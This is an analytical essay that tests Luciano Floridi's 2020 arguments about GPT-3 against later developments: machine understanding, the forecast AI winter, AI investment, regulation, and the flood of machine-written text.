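Language models that understand nothing could still be intelligent, unless intelligence requires understanding. Many AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of situations. By that definition, a machine that succeeded at enough different tasks would be intelligent, so agency without intelligence is close to a contradiction. Floridi uses the word to mean something that people have and chess programs do not. Both uses fit ordinary speech, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary.

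Montemayor (2021) develops the third premise in *Language and Intelligence*, which assesses GPT-3 by the conversational standards of Turing's 1950 paper and distinguishes clever automation from genuine linguistic intelligence. People in conversation attend to things together, act together, and have intentions and motives for speaking, and this is how they build the common ground that makes a remark relevant. GPT-3 seems to have no such intentions, and Montemayor concludes that it can produce fake and unreliable exchanges while passing for intelligent.

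Montemayor's criterion separates GPT-3 from people quite clearly, since GPT-3 often did not even behave like a partner in a conversation. Later chat assistants do, because developers have trained them to respond to users. Floridi and colleagues deny that such training makes a model a participant. They say that a reward changes the model's parameters, but that the model does not take the reward as a reason and cannot be held responsible for what it says. With these later models, the dispute returns to whether something that behaves as if it had intentions has them.

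No output alone could refute Floridi's thesis, because he expects machines without intelligence to succeed at more and more tasks. This need not make the thesis empty. If it matters how a result comes about, evidence about the inner workings of models should matter too. Yet when Wu and others provided some, Floridi and colleagues called it a more complex form of circumvention. It is fair to ask what finding about a model's workings, short of proof that it has experiences, they would accept as evidence against the thesis.

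Floridi's best answer is Ockham's razor, the principle of not assuming more than an explanation needs. If pattern-matching over texts written by people is enough to explain what a model does, there is no reason to assume that it also understands. Chess supports him, since programs beat every human player and hardly anyone thinks the programs understand what a game is. He can also point to how people adapt the world to machines. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on mathematics that people had already rewritten for Lean.

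The razor also creates a problem for Floridi, however, because better performance can weaken the claim that a simpler explanation is enough. An explanation of a chess program has to cover only one skill, whereas a single language model translates, writes code and helps to prove theorems. Pattern-matching sounds like an alternative to understanding when it means repeating familiar phrases, but it is less clearly an alternative when it has to account for a new proof, even one that an expert guided, because it may then describe how the understanding works. Similarly, the firing of neurons explains human speech without showing that people understand nothing. The razor puts the burden of proof on those who attribute understanding to machines, but that burden has become easier to meet since 2020.

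### What Floridi has conceded

Floridi has held the same basic view throughout. In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he wrote that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible. In the 2023 editorial, he wrote that language models "do not think, reason or understand" and are no step towards the AI of science fiction. He showed ChatGPT failing to answer "Laura" when asked for the name of the only daughter of Laura's mother. He also told readers to forget about a model passing the Turing Test, but GPT-4.5 passed it two years later.

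In the same editorial, Floridi at least partly rejects the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots". He writes that models do not just repeat or juxtapose texts but synthesise them in new ways, rather like a lazy student who assembles an essay from a dozen sources. He also calls ChatGPT a new form of agency. Unlike a sea wave, which also has effects, ChatGPT can learn to have better ones.

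His list of what machines can do has grown considerably since then. In a September 2026 interview, ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, he says that AI systems translate, diagnose, check legal documents and "do advanced maths" without understanding anything. He says his phone plays chess far better than he does but understands no more than his grandmother's coffee pot. In November he told the Italian news agency Italpress, in *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati”* (2026), that AI is an extremely powerful tool. Garcia (2026), in *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação*, introduces an interview posted on 3 December, whose listed subjects include OpenAI and a Millennium Problem. In it, Floridi grants that the change AI brings is "surprising" but insists that nobody should call it intelligence. The title of the 2026 Spanish edition of his latest book, *Esto no es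 inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence"), makes the same point.

Floridi has thus conceded a great deal about how well machines perform, but he still denies that they understand anything. The concessions do little damage to his theory, because the GPT-3 paper had set no limit on what machines could do, but they do remove some of his evidence. In 2023 he could still illustrate the absence of understanding with a simple riddle, and by 2026 he relied on the comparison with the coffee pot. He also argues that a system that understands nothing cannot answer for what it does, however well it performs, so responsibility stays with the people who design, buy and deploy it.

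In 2024 Chiriatti and four colleagues proposed in *Nature Human Behaviour* that AI forms a "System 0", an addition to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. People hand over part of the work of sorting and processing information to System 0 before they start to think. They argue that System 0 doesn't grasp meaning itself, so people must interpret what it gives them. This keeps the 2020 view that the machine lacks understanding, but treats the machine as part of human thought.

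### General AI in two senses

The claim that only "uninformed science fiction" could see GPT-3 as the beginning of general AI should be judged separately on performance and on understanding.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, is a useful measure of breadth of performance. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, and two other leading models about 21 per cent.

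A system that falls short on most projects does not yet have general intelligence, as measured by performance, and the index leaves out all manual work. But a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months is very fast. The models behind it descend from the approach that GPT-3 made famous, training one large model on text and then using it for almost everything. Developers have added a lot since, including training by reward, which Floridi credited for ChatGPT's lead over GPT-3. People who saw GPT-3 in 2020 as an early step towards machines with very broad abilities were therefore largely right, and it was wrong to call them "uninformed".

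Floridi and Chiriatti's claim was about understanding, and no later result refutes it. Their argument doesn't establish it either, because it assumes that learning from text alone cannot amount to any understanding. A modest version of the claim is plausible for GPT-3 itself. Its grasp of meaning may have been patchy, though that is still more than a typewriter has.

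## The forecasts: an AI winter and mass-produced text

Besides the argument about understanding, the two papers of 2020 contain forecasts about money, jobs, law and writing, which later events can test.

In *AI and Its New Winter*, Floridi describes a winter as the stage when "technology, business, and the media" leave their comfortable bubble and come to terms with what AI can and cannot do. Investors become more discerning, and journalists move on to the next fad. He names two large past winters, in the late 1970s and around 1990, and writes that "a new AI winter is coming". He gives no date, but he evidently thought it was not far off, because he cites three articles from 2019 that already discussed the prospect, and he asks how people will receive "whatever AI will survive the new winter".

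Floridi also worries that people overreact during AI winters and, in their disappointment, throw out useful tools along with the illusions. He advises treating AI as "a normal technology", neither a miracle nor a plague. For each use, he says, people should ask whether AI replaces what came before, as the car replaced the carriage; adds another variety, as the motorcycle did to the bicycle; or extends it, as the smartwatch did the analogue watch.

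### Money and attention since 2020

The yearly totals for corporate investment in AI come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. They cover acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and public share offerings.

| Year | Investment (billion dollars) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 103.3 | – |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
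| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

Investment fell by 44 per cent between 2021 and 2023, the closest thing to a winter in these figures. More than half of the fall came from companies buying fewer AI firms, while interest rates were rising and technology companies in general found it harder to raise money. Even at its lowest, investment was nearly twice its level in 2019, the last full year before the forecast.

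Adoption also stalled for a while. In McKinsey's yearly surveys, the share of organisations using AI stayed between 50 and 60 per cent from 2019 to 2023. It then rose to 88 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, though AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, were still rare in almost every part of a business. Stanford HAI also report that generative AI, which produces text and images, reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In the United States, the figure was only 28 per cent.

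Journalists kept writing about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the dip, and the coverage that followed was so heavy that researchers studied it. *Ask Me Anything* (2026) examines how the *New York Times*, company websites and well-known technologists built up excitement about chatbots over the next 21 months. Nerlich (2025), who traces the history of the metaphors, notes that the term "AI winter" became more prominent after 2022, along with "AI hype", "AI boom" and "AI bubble".

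No AI winter by Floridi's definition had arrived by November 2026, when Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars in its initial public offering, the most any company has raised in one. That is more than three quarters of all corporate investment in AI in 2019. The shares were priced at 83 dollars and ended the first day at 97.17, which made the company worth about 1.75 trillion dollars, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Straits Times.

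The best defence of the editorial is that Floridi was warning against hype and set no deadline. His advice to judge each use of AI soberly was good, and it doesn't depend on investment figures. But a forecast without a date can't be proved wrong, so it would deserve little credit if a winter came in 2030, and anyone who stayed out of the field in 2020 because of it would have missed the largest boom in its history. Floridi applies a stricter standard to others. He told ISSNAF in September 2026, speaking of those who foretold the end of work, that "predictions that carry dates can be checked". In his 2025 book, he dates the new era of AI especially from the release of GPT-3 in June 2020, four months after he forecast the winter.

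### Why a bubble is not yet a winter

Floridi returned to the subject in September 2024 with a paper called "Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble". He compared AI with five earlier bubbles: the dot-com and telecom bubbles around 2000, Chinese technology shares in 2014 and 2015, cryptocurrencies, and the technology shares of 2020 and 2021. A summary by the trade publication PPC Land lists the five features he found in all of them:

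- a technology that might really change things
- speculation that runs ahead of what it can do
- new ways of valuing companies
- many small investors
- weak regulation

Floridi argued that investors in AI looked at a model's parameter count or benchmark scores when they should have looked at profits. OpenAI was heading for a loss of perhaps 5 billion dollars that year, yet investors valued it at more than 100 billion.

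Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, also thought the bubble might be starting to deflate, citing falling share prices and disappointing returns. But investment more than doubled the following year. DirectIndustry's *Is Generative AI Just Another Tech Bubble?* (2024) reports that Peter Oppenheimer of the bank Goldman Sachs disagreed that there was a bubble. He thought the rise in AI shares continued the high returns that technology companies had earned since 2008, though his analysis did not rule out a crash.

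The case for an AI bubble was still strong in late 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic was unprofitable under standard accounting rules when it went public, and had committed to spending 900 billion dollars on computing in the coming years, 70 billion of it within twelve months. The record offering therefore paid for little more than the first year. Ortutay adds that Anthropic already owed 6.2 billion dollars, a debt it describes in its filings as "substantial", and that borrowing had become more expensive. But the revenue of the leading AI companies has grown unusually fast, so investors are no longer relying on promises alone.

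Floridi still complains that AI is oversold. Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026) reports that he said in New York in November 2026 that the big technology companies had sold too many promises. In an earlier interview with Rossitto, *Humanity ready for the Ai challenge, companies invest in semantic capital*, he called the idea that AI does everything "a big blunder".

None of this makes the winter forecast correct. In a bubble, people are still investing, at prices far higher than profits can justify, whereas in a winter the money and the interest have gone. A crash may turn a bubble into a winter, but does not always do so. When the dot-com bubble burst, many companies failed and share prices collapsed, but people kept using the web more and more. Floridi likewise expects the AI bubble to burst and many firms to disappear, while the technology keeps its long-term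 value. If so, his 2024 forecast could come true without the loss of interest he predicted in 2020.

In 2024 he also tried to separate the two ideas by saying that AI's earlier ups and downs were "technological and scientific, not financial and economical". This is hard to accept, because governments cut research funding in the 1970s and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s. It is also difficult to reconcile with his own editorial, which treated more discerning investment as a sign of an AI winter.

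### The list of myths

In much of the editorial, Floridi attacks what he calls "a web of myths" about AI. He calls the people who spread these myths sophists who should be ashamed and apologise. Six years later, he told ISSNAF that he had not changed his mind and asked for the apology again.

The first myth was that a superintelligence would destroy millions of jobs, replacing lawyers, doctors, journalists, researchers and drivers. Stanford HAI finds no large-scale job losses in overall employment data. But the number of employed software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, and a third of organisations expect AI to shrink their workforce within a year. Floridi answers that companies often blame AI for cuts, such as Amazon's 30,000 office jobs, when the causes are more ordinary, and that the main problem is a mismatch of skills. He is less dismissive in his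 2025 book, where he warns that AI is automating white-collar work and "could displace many workers".

On existential risk, Floridi's main complaint was that people who feared a machine takeover ignored war, poverty and global warming. That argument concerns priorities and doesn't show that the danger is unreal. The fear was also not limited to headline-seekers. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The question is still open, so it is wrong to call the danger a "myth". Floridi nevertheless maintains, as he told Italpress, that the real fears concern who controls what, the use of data and the effect on the environment.

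Floridi was largely right that legislation was coming, at least in the European Union. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed in August. Floridi sat on the expert group whose guidelines shaped the Act's ethical framework. But sceptics who thought the law would be too slow also had a point. The first draft, from April 2021, had no specific rules for models like GPT-3, so lawmakers had to add them later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Floridi argued in the editorial that law sets the direction of innovation and needn't match its speed, but duties have only a weak influence on companies that don't yet have to obey them.

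Floridi also called it a myth that AI is a black box nobody can ever explain. He compared it to city traffic, which makes sense at a general level even if we can't know why each driver is there. Researchers have since found some of the pathways that language models use to add numbers, which supports him. But they cannot yet explain most of what a large model does, and in his 2025 book Floridi asks whether AI systems are explainable at all. Secrecy also makes the systems harder to explain. According to Stanford HAI, the most capable ones are the least transparent, because companies increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their models and datasets.

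Finally, Floridi rejected the view that people would never agree on ethical principles for AI, and pointed to the similar lists that the EU, the OECD and China had drawn up. Agreement on general principles has since grown, and UNESCO's member states adopted a common recommendation in 2021. Applying the principles is harder, because governments can all endorse fairness and human control but still disagree about facial recognition or autonomous weapons. The United States and Britain declined to sign even the general declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

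### Cheap text and the people who write it

Floridi and Chiriatti based their forecasts about writing on how well GPT-3 wrote. They gave it the first sentence of *Sanditon*, Jane Austen's unfinished novel, in which a carriage overturns on a rough lane. In Austen's version a gentleman sprains his foot. GPT-3 continued differently, and Floridi and Chiriatti thought injuring the passengers made sense for a writer who knew only the first sentence. They also called its Italian continuation of Dante's sonnet to Beatrice impressive, since its training text was probably mostly English. These two samples were unscored and have the same weakness as the three tests. But the forecasts assumed only that machine-written prose would be good enough for manuals, summaries and web pages, and that assumption proved correct. Floridi and Chiriatti called the change they predicted the biggest in writing since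 the word processor.

Floridi and Chiriatti's first forecast was that writers would have less traditional writing to do. This soon happened to freelance writers. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) compared advertisements on a large online job platform before and after ChatGPT appeared. Within eight months, demand for work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21 per cent relative to work that needed manual skills, and demand for writing had fallen most, by about 30 per cent. Such platforms handle short, standard jobs, so the figure is weak evidence about novelists or staff reporters. AI often helped people who kept their jobs, as Floridi and Chiriatti had also expected. Studies collected by Stanford HAI report a 50 per cent gain in marketing output.

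This forecast is in some tension with Floridi's February 2020 editorial, where he listed the replacement of journalists among the tall tales. In November, he and Chiriatti reported that Microsoft had sacked dozens of journalists and replaced them with software. The two statements are compatible if the tall tale was only about a superintelligence taking over whole professions, since Floridi and Chiriatti expected the remaining work to need plenty of human brain power. But Floridi's own theory makes the milder fear, that ordinary software will take some jobs, more reasonable than he allowed in the editorial, because a machine that can do a task without understanding it could replace workers without being superintelligent.

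Floridi and Chiriatti thought that writers would have to replace cut and paste with "prompt & collate", the skill of writing good prompts and combining the best results. The *Guardian* had just spliced together an article this way from eight GPT-3 essays. Prompts still matter, as the car wash question showed in 2026, but newer models handle plain requests far better and can compare and merge drafts themselves. Floridi no longer recommends the skill as a basis for education, and told ISSNAF that universities should teach fundamentals and not chase "prompt engineering".

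Floridi and Chiriatti's forecast of "semantic garbage" has come true. They predicted that text would become as cheap as plastic objects and that people would publish whatever they could generate at the press of a key. Graphite, a marketing company, estimated in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that about half of new English-language web articles were AI-generated by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. The estimate relies on error-prone detection software, but even a much lower figure would be a large change in two years. Merriam-Webster chose "slop", meaning low-quality AI content, as its word of the year for 2025. Floridi and Chiriatti were wrong to worry that the text would strain the world's storage. A 100,000-word novel takes up about 0.6 megabytes, so a one-terabyte disk could hold more than 1.6 million of them.

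They also expected more disinformation, with texts fitted more closely to each reader's tastes. AI has made false articles cheaper to produce, but tailoring seems to have less effect than they feared. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the arguments added little. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to supply many facts and figures, had a much larger effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Floridi's 2025 book puts personalisation at the centre of what he calls "hyperpersuasion", so this result counts against his later view too.

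Floridi has changed his mind about whether readers care who wrote a text. In 2020 he and Chiriatti wrote that people would probably not notice, or even mind, whether a machine had written it, just as nobody cares who mowed the lawn. The prediction that people would not notice has held up well in tests with short texts. But Floridi now argues that AI is forcing a consumer culture that cared only about the finished product to think again about where things come from. He writes that it matters a great deal whether Anne Frank or ChatGPT wrote a page of a diary.

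Floridi and Chiriatti suggested that the Pulitzer and Nobel prizes might need new rules, and the Pulitzer board now asks entrants to disclose their use of AI. Rie Kudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024 and then said that about 5 per cent of her novel came word for word from ChatGPT.

Floridi and Chiriatti took a French music society's recognition of an AI composer as a sign that copyright law was adapting to machine authors. In the United States, however, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to be protected by copyright. The costliest disputes have been over the books used to train the models, a subject their GPT-3 paper doesn't discuss. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books. In his later book, Floridi asks for clearer rules on training data.

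Floridi and Chiriatti wanted a clearly marked boundary between human and machine work, like the visible repairs on a restored vase. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to mark it in a way software can detect. Text is the hardest case, because rewording a passage can remove a hidden mark, and a person and a machine often write it together. Floridi and Chiriatti jokingly labelled their own paper "100% pure human semantics", a claim readers could not verify.
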